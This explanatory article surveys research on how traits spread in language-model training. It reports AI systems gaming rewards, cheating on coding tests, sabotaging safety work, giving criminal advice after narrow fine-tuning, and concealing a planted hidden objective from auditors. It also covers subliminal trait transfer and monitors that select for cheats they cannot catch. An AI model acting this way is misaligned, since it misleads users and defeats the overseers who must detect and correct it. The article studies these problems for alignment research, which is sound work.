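The reward in this example need not depend on cheerfulness. The step might multiply the probability of every correct answer by 1.5 and that of every wrong one by 0.5. If 80 percent of the cheerful answers and 30 percent of the others were correct, the average multipliers would be 1.3 and 0.8 respectively. If training continued until every answer was correct, the cheerful share would level off at 64 percent, because cheerful answers would no longer be correct more often than the others.

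Soubki and colleagues simulated a case like this with 512 prompts and 16 possible outputs for each. The reward depended on an output's hidden quality and not on the trait. The trait spread when it was more common among good outputs and declined when it was more common among bad ones. In a small sample of outputs, the trait can also covary with quality by chance, which is a form of the random drift discussed earlier.

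### Copying a user's hints

The same researchers then looked for hitchhiking in a real language model. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic problems, such as (36 + 22) × 6. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Some runs had no hints. In the others, each problem came with a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B", and the hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the run.

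To measure how much the model relied on hints, they gave it 512 new problems, each twice with a different wrong hint. They measured how much more often it chose a particular wrong option when the hint was for that option than when it was for another. This difference is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them.

After training with hints that were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint. After training with less accurate hints or none, changing the hint had almost no effect on its answers. In every condition, the sum of the covariances over 100 updates was within 0.033 of the measured change.

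The difference between 25 and 50 percent makes sense because a blind guess among four options is right 25 percent of the time. The model had to answer with a single letter, so it had little chance to work through the arithmetic. If it was mostly guessing, copying hints that were right 50 percent of the time would double its reward, while copying those that were right 25 percent of the time would gain it nothing.

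Half of the hints in the 50 percent runs were wrong and copying them earned nothing, so missing coverage can't explain this error. Copying hints spread because it did better on average than anything else the model was likely to try. Copying a good hint also directly causes a correct answer, whereas the foxes' floppy ears only accompanied the trait being selected. The simulation is therefore a clearer case of a trait spreading alongside rewarded behaviour, while the hint experiment is closer to a shortcut that training rewards more often than it punishes.

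### Features inside the model

Soubki and colleagues also tracked traits in a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Before training a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, they chose 15 of the 32,768 features. Five were most active in correct solutions, five were most active in wrong ones, and five had almost no correlation with correctness.

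Training changed only the layers after the one where the features were measured, so the same text produced the same scores throughout. The average scores could change only if the model began to write different texts. Features associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened within about five steps, although accuracy continued to improve. The changes calculated from the equation correlated at 0.98 with the measured ones.

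When training could change every layer, the last term of the equation mattered too. In the first three steps of one run, the model wrote more of the texts that activated a certain feature, which raised the feature's average by 0.10. But the same texts came to activate the feature less, which lowered the average by 0.15. Someone who watched only the average would have concluded from the small decline that training worked against those texts, when it favoured them.

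These close matches are more a check on the measurements than a test of a theory of training. The equation follows from the definition of an average, so it holds whatever caused the reweighting. It also requires the output probabilities from after the update, so it can describe a change only once it has happened. A feature's correlation with reward before training predicted the direction of its change well, but not the size. A forecast would also require a theory of how that correlation changes as the model learns.

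### Misalignment that spreads to other subjects

The hint experiment tested the model on the kind of problem it had trained on, but bad behaviour can also spread to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that their model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions selected by the researchers, and 6 percent of the time on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

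Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect outside code, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

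The Price equation can't explain this spread on its own. The car maintenance data contained no requests for quick money, so training never directly favoured one answer to such a request over another. Something in the model must connect the two subjects.

One possible source of such traits is the characters that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. Suppose that 1 percent of a model's answers come from a malicious character, who writes insecure code 90 percent of the time, while the usual assistant does so 5 percent of the time. The malicious character then accounts for 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15 percent, of the insecure code. Training that favours insecure code will therefore favour this character and its other traits, such as its views on how to make money. If the prompt asks for insecure examples for a security course, the usual assistant will write them as readily as the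 malicious character, whose share stays at 1 percent.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found internal features that fit this explanation. They compared GPT-4o's activity before and after training on bad advice, and looked for features that had become more active. They associate one of these features with a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Some reasoning models that had learned to write insecure code also mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning.

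Similar features exist in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models and produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time by strengthening single features. The web documents most closely related to these features included stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same content did. A model can apparently learn from text about villains without behaving like one, unless it is trained to give a villain's answers as the assistant.

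Nadaf identified a set of such directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. Adding them to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

Nadaf found that the loss has about seven times as much total curvature along the directions in which a model easily becomes misaligned as along comparable random directions. Moving along these directions would therefore raise the loss on data that exercised the affected behaviour. Narrow fine-tuning can still move the model this way if its data don't include such behaviour, so the problem looks more like missing coverage than a flat direction in the original loss.

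It is less clear why training doesn't teach a model only to write bad code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites research by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that the broad solution is easier for the optimiser to find than the narrow one. A narrow rule such as "write insecure code but otherwise behave normally" could also fit the training data, but it requires the model to learn an exception. If they are right, emergent misalignment is another effect of inductive bias.

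The size of the effect varies widely. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports misalignment in 6.6 percent of coherent answers from an open coding model with 32 billion parameters, close to the 4.7 percent that Betley and colleagues had found for it. In Nadaf's own runs, the figure was between 1.8 and 5.2 percent after training on insecure code and slightly higher, between 4.5 and 8.0 percent, after training on the same code with an educational purpose. This reverses the result of the original control experiment, so the simple explanation that a model infers malice from its data doesn't fit every model.

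### Misalignment after reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning has the same effect as fine-tuning on bad answers, even though it gives the model only a numerical reward instead of examples to imitate. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice on health, law or car maintenance. Misalignment increased in many of these runs. They suggest that a numerical reward is enough because the model already has a representation of the misaligned behaviour.

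The misalignment was stronger in a version of o3-mini that had no safety training. When GPT-4o was instead fine-tuned on written answers, safety training made no meaningful difference. We would expect this difference if traits spread by covarying with rewarded behaviour. Because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, its effect depends on how often different characters appear in them.

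Developers sometimes reward cheating by accident. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied the effects in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. According to Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, MacDiarmid's team further pretrained models on facts about reward hacks, then trained them in environments where they could cheat. The models reliably learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting to sabotage safety work.

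The two developments coincided, which suggests that learning to cheat led to the other behaviour. Results from a method similar to the security-course control support this interpretation. When the training prompt includes an instruction to misbehave, the misbehaviour tends not to carry over to prompts without it, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a version of this method reduced the misalignment. Cheating on request is presumably weaker evidence about a model's character than cheating against the user's wishes.

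Reward hacking doesn't always cause misalignment on this scale. Wang and colleagues studied it on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Even this narrower spread is worrying, because developers would need to rely on the model's honesty and cooperation with oversight to discover the cheating.

### Good behaviour can spread too

In June 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI reported that beneficial traits can spread in the same way. They wrote realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about risks and openness to correction, in 12 domains such as health, law and engineering. They compared two models that started from the same point and received the same amount of reinforcement learning. One trained only on the usual mix of tasks, while the other spent 5 percent of its training on these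 conversations and was rewarded for showing the traits.

The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and helpfulness, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. The tests came from many researchers and used different formats and graders.

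Another version of the experiment limited the trait training to conversations about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests that had nothing to do with health. On a test with impossible coding tasks, where a model can succeed only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Its score on a general misalignment test rose only from 0.84 to 0.88, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

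The reward seems to have caused these gains, since the conversations alone were not enough. When the researchers used the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative tests improved significantly, compared with seven when they rewarded the beneficial traits.

Some of the improvement could come from caution, because the trained model refused 23.9 percent of requests in the safety tests, compared with 13.2 percent for the other model. In ordinary conversations, refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. But the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when counting only requests that neither model refused. Its scores for science, mathematics and coding didn't fall.

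How far the traits spread is debatable. Being truthful about a medical study and not cheating on a coding test are different tasks, but both may depend on the same general tendency towards honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues include this possibility in their hypothesis. If it is correct, a developer doesn't have to reward honesty in every subject, but accidentally rewarding dishonesty in one subject could also affect the others.

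They also fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice to see whether the good behaviour would last. Its score on a set of alignment questions fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a model from before reinforcement learning. The beneficial traits may not be what protected the model, because reinforcement learning of any kind might have made it harder to change.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

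A trait can even spread through data that seem unrelated to it. In experiments on subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

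Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe the original explanation, which depends on the two models starting from the same parameters. A simplified version takes only a few lines of algebra. Let δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its preference, and let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on number prompts respond to each parameter. The outputs of the teacher and the student then differ by about Jδ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate. Multiplying this by δ shows how far the step goes in the teacher's direction:

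δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

A square can't be negative, so copying the teacher on any data moves the student closer to the teacher or, at worst, neither closer nor further away. The numbers don't need to refer to animals, as long as they depend on some of the parameters that changed when the teacher acquired its preference. In a student that started from different parameters, the direction δ would have no particular meaning.

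Tang and colleagues tested how much the common origin matters, using Pythia models with 160 million parameters and, for the last comparison, OLMo models. They trained many students on numbers from biased teachers and counted the students that favoured their teacher's animal more than any control student did.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
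|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

A common origin therefore makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary for it. The typical effect between unrelated models is even smaller than the medians in the table, because they leave out students that didn't exceed the controls.

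Part of the signal is in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept each number's frequency but removed any pattern in the order. Training on the new data still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in three Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in four OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites research that traces the effect to a small set of tokens where teachers with different traits would make different predictions. Training without those tokens mostly removed the effect.

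The signal can also be imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a teacher model whose favourite colour was emerald. Training on numbers the teacher generated sometimes increased a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

It is uncertain how much subliminal learning matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depended on how many directions LoRA fine-tuning could change, and that it disappeared with full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter. It also depended on the prompt. In one experiment, a student model named wolves in 50 percent of its answers when the test prompt began with the standard instructions used in training, but in only 13 percent when the prompt left them out. However, Tang and colleagues found the effect with full fine-tuning in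 a small Pythia model, so it is not purely a product of LoRA, though it seems fragile.

### What the starting model makes available

Reinforcement learning can't reweight an output that the model never produces, so whether a trait spreads depends on both how common it is at the start and how strongly it is rewarded.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a puzzle game. A key usually opens a locked chest, but if it fails several times, the player should conclude that the lock has changed and use a hammer. The researchers trained small models on 9 million games they had generated themselves, which let them control how often the models saw a player switch to the hammer.

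They then used a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training favours the attempts that did better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, the group teaches the model nothing. If a single attempt has probability p of switching tools and winning, the chance that a group of N attempts contains at least one such success is

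1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success, a group of eight has about a 0.8 percent chance of containing at least one success. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that the number of successful groups expected before training predicted well whether a run would learn to switch. Half of the runs learned it when about 35 successful groups were expected. At 0.8 percent per group, that would take about 4,400 groups, or 35,000 attempts.

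When switching made up 1 in 232 or fewer of the relevant decisions in the original games, none of 90 runs learned it. Switching became even rarer because training continued to reward the key. But most runs at the 1 in 232 level did learn to switch with four or eight times as much training. Similarly, a longer run could still teach a model the rewarded kinds of cheating that many models probably never try.

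Runs that learned to switch tools usually did so for all nine kinds of obstacle in the test. In one case, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of choosing that tool there rose by 93 percentage points. Success with other obstacles had reinforced a general habit of trying something else after a failure.

The starting model can also decide between behaviours that earn the same reward. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, analysed a simple mathematical model of this. Each behaviour has a score that determines its probability, and the gradient changes the score by

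probability × (reward − average reward).

If two behaviours are equally successful, training reinforces the more common one more strongly, which widens its lead. Suppose that they start at 6 and 4 percent of attempts and that all other attempts fail. By the time 99 percent of attempts succeed, the first behaviour accounts for about 91 percent of all attempts and the second for less than 8. In the example of the cheerful answers, by contrast, training treated all correct answers alike, so their relative proportions never changed.

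Geodesic applied the same calculation to motives. In this version, a model can succeed at a task out of an aligned motive or a misaligned one, and the two lead to different behaviour only outside training. Whichever motive is more common at the start becomes dominant. The reward rises the same way in both cases, so a developer couldn't tell from the reward which motive was taking over. The researchers stress that these calculations don't prove that language models behave this way.

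In real language models, the effect of training can depend heavily on the starting point. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports experiments in which reinforcement learning rewarded answers to arithmetic problems at random. For one saved version of OLMo 2, average accuracy rose by 26.8 points from 13.5 percent, mainly because four of eight runs reached 59 percent or more. For other versions from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from a fall of 11.8 points to a gain smaller than the first version's. Random rewards contain no information about arithmetic, so the ability must already have been in the model. Perhaps one way of answering gained a small lead by chance, which then grew as in Geodesic's model.

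A model that first learns a good behaviour may not keep it if a worse one earns more reward. Geodesic considered a model that can solve 80 percent of its tasks honestly but could get full reward on all of them by cheating. If cheating is rare enough at first, the model learns to solve the tasks honestly, but with enough further training it switches to cheating.

The variety of training tasks also affects which traits spread. *Physics of RL*, an essay that uses another simple mathematical model, compares reward-seeking with habits that also earn reward. A habit that suits one kind of task is reinforced only by success at that kind of task, while reward-seeking can be reinforced by success at all of them. Sufficiently diverse training can therefore make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first, though the rarer it is, the more diversity this takes.

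## Whether stronger pressure or wider training removes hidden errors

Developers who suspect that a model has hidden errors can train it harder on the same objective or train it on more kinds of situations. Harder training can correct errors that are penalized only weakly, but errors that never lower the score in training require new situations in which they do. Both approaches can backfire when the score itself is flawed.

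### Training harder on a flawed reward

If a reward only approximates what developers want, a model can keep gaining reward while its answers get worse. This effect, called reward over-optimisation, is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Researchers had often seen the effect, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure it systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

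Having people judge answers throughout training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores. As the proxy score rose, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

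The curve depends on how far the language model has moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues measured this distance, d, as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score was about

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

and for best-of-n sampling, which picks the answer with the highest proxy score out of n, it was about

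R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α describes the early improvement and β how quickly it disappears. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, best-of-n sampling does best with about 150 answers, and with about 24 million the gold score is back where it started. Gao and colleagues chose the second formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. The first formula probably fails for very small d, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

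Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Making the language model five times larger barely changed the distance at which the gold score peaked.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any gain in proxy score is then real, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving answers. On this view, over-optimisation comes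 mostly from gaps in the reward model's training data, which harder training of the language model exposes.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers:

| Answer | Share of the model's output | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward correctly ranks A above B, and C is rare, so the reward looks reliable on ordinary output. That output has an average quality of 0.74. Picking the best-rewarded of four answers raises the average to 0.84, because the pick is usually an A. Picking the best-rewarded of 100 lowers it to 0.47, because 87 percent of batches that size contain at least one C.

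### Over-optimisation in newer work

The same pattern appears in newer models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. A larger reference model, trained on votes on Reddit stories, was used to rate the writers. With one judge, which wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, the writer's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, this drop means the reference model would prefer a story from the writer at its peak to one from step 460 about 85 percent of the time.

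Training had raised that judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories from 60 to 83 percent. But the untrained version of the judge produced a writer rated 542 at the same step, slightly better than the 501 for the trained judge's writer. Judges that gave only a verdict were less accurate on the fixed stories than judges that reasoned first, yet their writers reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The reference was a verdict-only model, which may have favoured the verdict-only judges, and a smaller follow-up with a different reference was inconclusive. Accuracy on a fixed test is still poor evidence of how reliable a judge will be once a model optimises against it.

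Over-optimisation can also do harm almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model whose accuracy fell from 50 percent at step 15 to 44 percent at step 30 and 33 percent at step 45, while its proxy reward rose. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

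Optimising a flawed reward doesn't always make true quality rise and then fall. If a proxy gives every answer five points too many, it still ranks them correctly, and optimising it does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a similar example and cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues on methods that select among a model's answers. With these methods, true quality could improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then improve, depending on the conditions. The outcome depends on whether optimisation favours the answers that the proxy overrates.

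Developers can retrain the reward model on the new kinds of answer the language model gives as it changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found that updates corrected a proxy that predicted only an expert's numerical scores, but the language model over-optimised it again within 200 steps of each update. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was harder to over-optimise.

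### The case for leaving some slack

These results favor stopping before the reward reaches its maximum. In the example with three answers, a developer who picks from four gets better answers than one who picks from 100. Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At any given distance from the original model, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty.

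Slack lets values differ from a reward. Many people, for example, would refuse a machine that gave them constant pleasure. But Carlsmith doubts that the difference will be an improvement, though he considers one possible reason for optimism, which is that a policy such as "just be honest" may be simpler than the alternatives. Some people seem to settle on it even though honesty isn't always rewarded. Carlsmith remains wary of relying on this.

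For ordinary answers, the over-optimisation experiments provide a better reason. Gao and colleagues optimised language models that had already learned from human demonstrations, so a model that stayed close to its starting point kept much of what it had learned. But staying close also preserves the starting model's hidden errors, and the gold score wouldn't reflect any that the test questions didn't bring out. Early stopping is therefore a sensible precaution against a reward with known flaws, but a poor way to remove hidden errors. A better reward model raises the highest gold score that the model reaches during optimisation.

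### Wider training and goals that used to coincide

Varied training works by including situations where goals that used to earn the same reward no longer do. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly separated the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of running right. Similarly, an agent that pursues gold and one that pursues gold coins earn the same reward until some level contains a gold cupcake. If such levels are rare, the pressure against the wrong goal is still weak, but adding more of them, or training longer on the same mixture, can increase it.

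To build these levels, developers have to think of the wrong goal or produce enough variety to expose it by accident. They also have to be able to create a situation where the goal would affect the model's behavior. Carlsmith calls training on such situations "mundane" adversarial training. He contrasts it with attempts to learn what a model would do in situations developers can't stage, such as when it has escaped their control or when the true date is ten years later. A goal that would matter only in those situations can persist through highly varied training.

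Reward-seeking can also persist when training is more varied. On the cupcake level, a reward-seeking agent takes the coin. Wider training may therefore remove many mistaken goals but leave reward-seeking in place, or even encourage it.

### Why variety may favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

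The fixed amount of computation matters because adding environments then leaves fewer attempts for each one. A million attempts divided among ten environments is 100,000 each, but divided among 10,000 environments it is only 100 each. A habit that works in a single environment then has only 100 attempts in which to develop, while all million attempts can still reinforce a strategy that works everywhere. If developers increased computation in proportion to the number of environments, narrow habits would have as many attempts to develop as before.

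The earlier essay *Physics of RL* works through a simple version of this competition. In each environment, an attempt either involves reasoning about reward, with probability p, or doesn't. The expected reward is

R = p · s + (1 − p) · h

where s is the average reward of attempts that involve such reasoning and h is the average reward of those that don't. Training raises p when s is greater than h. It also raises s and h themselves, each in proportion to how often the model makes that kind of attempt. Both can eventually reach the maximum, so reward-seeking isn't necessary for success.

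With one environment, a rare tendency to seek reward can take over in two ways. It may start with an advantage that ordinary habits are slow to erase, or it may improve so quickly that it overtakes them. More environments help it when what the model learns about seeking reward in one environment carries over to others better than ordinary habits do. In simulations with these assumptions, the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to win, N, followed a nearly straight line against its initial probability, p₀, when both axes were logarithmic. This corresponds to a power law,

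N ≈ C · p₀^(−k)

where C and k are constants. If k were 0.5, making reward-seeking 100 times rarer at the start would mean that it needed ten times as many environments to win. The slope was similar in three simulated arrangements of environments, but the essay adjusted the scale of each one to make the results comparable, so the absolute numbers mean little.

The result depends on assumptions that the essay calls unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the model do the task when it does think about reward. In practice, a model that has worked out what the grader rewards still has to write the code. The essay notes that relaxing this assumption would make it easier for reward-seeking to win out. A commenter objected that the analysis also ignores how hard each skill is to learn. If reward-seeking mostly relies on ordinary skills, it may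 not be worth learning, but if it replaces thousands of separate habits, it could be easier to learn than they are.

Good strategies can also work in many environments, as arithmetic and trying to do what the user wants both do. This kind of transfer seems to have helped the training on beneficial traits described in the previous section. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several simple motives that could do as well as possible in training. It adds that aligned motives can come close when developers use inoculation prompting, which means asking for the misbehaviour in the training prompt. More varied training environments therefore make it more important that the intended behaviour also earns the highest reward.

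There is little evidence from real models. The o3 experiments found more reward-seeking later in training, but outsiders don't know how varied that training was. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways to tell whether the variety of their training explains the different results. A proper test would train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, using the same total computation for each copy.

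### Penalising a measured trait

Developers who can measure a bad trait might subtract that measurement from the reward. In terms of the Price equation, this makes the trait less common by making its covariance with the training update negative. But the penalty applies only to what the detector measures, so the trait can still spread in a form that the detector misses.

Suppose that 10 percent of a model's attempts cheat and a monitor catches nine cheats in ten. Half of the honest attempts earn reward, as do all the cheats the monitor misses, but caught cheats earn nothing. If training keeps only the rewarded attempts, the share of cheating falls from 10 to about 2 percent after one round. The developers now see no cheating, because only the cheats the monitor can't catch remain, but the share of those cheats has doubled from 1 percent. If honest attempts never improve, that share roughly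 doubles again in the next round, and undetected cheats make up more than half of all attempts after seven rounds.

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by letting the model learn from detected cheats, but confining that learning to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In their experiments, the removal could also prevent cheats that the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. This would make sense if both kinds of cheating depend on the same tendency, which the removable parameters had absorbed. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

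Correcting one known flaw in a reward can also leave the rest of it as exploitable as before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The models tended to write longer answers, so the researchers added a correction for length. The correction changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the original model, but it did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

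Developers can instead measure a trait without including it in the reward, and Soubki and colleagues recommend doing this throughout training. The model then gets no direct reward for fooling the detector that measures the trait. But if developers keep discarding runs until one passes, they still select for whatever the detector misses, though more slowly than if they trained against it.

### A blind search for a planted goal

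All these remedies are easier to apply once someone knows what the hidden error is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could find a bad goal in a model without knowing what to look for. One team at Anthropic planted the goal, and four other teams tried to find it.

The planted goal was to do whatever reward models rate highly, even when users wouldn't want it. The first team trained the model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these flaws, leaving out every example involving the other five. They also trained it to conceal its goal when questioned.

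The model also began to exploit the other five flaws, although training had never rewarded this. It could exploit flaws that it learned about only while answering. In one test, the prompt included a news article stating that reward models gave higher scores to answers with code blocks. When a user asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in a code block for no good reason. Memorising the 47 rewarded habits would not by itself explain this behaviour.

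The three teams with access to the model and its training data all identified the goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. The successful teams all found the small part of the training data that described the flaws. Some of their methods used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that were very active on those documents, while others drew out what the model had learned by questioning it. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues later found that a simpler search for documents with related meanings could have led to the same answer.

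The exercise had only four teams, which differed in size and experience, so it can't establish which method is best. It suggests that access to training data helps a great deal when the data include documents that describe the source of the problem. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their test unrealistically easy, although training the model to hide its goal made it harder in another way. When a goal survives because training didn't cover the cases that would expose it, there may be no such documents to find. The CoinRun training levels, for instance, contained nothing about preferring the right-hand wall to the coin, and an auditor could have learned of the problem from them only by noticing that the coin never moved.
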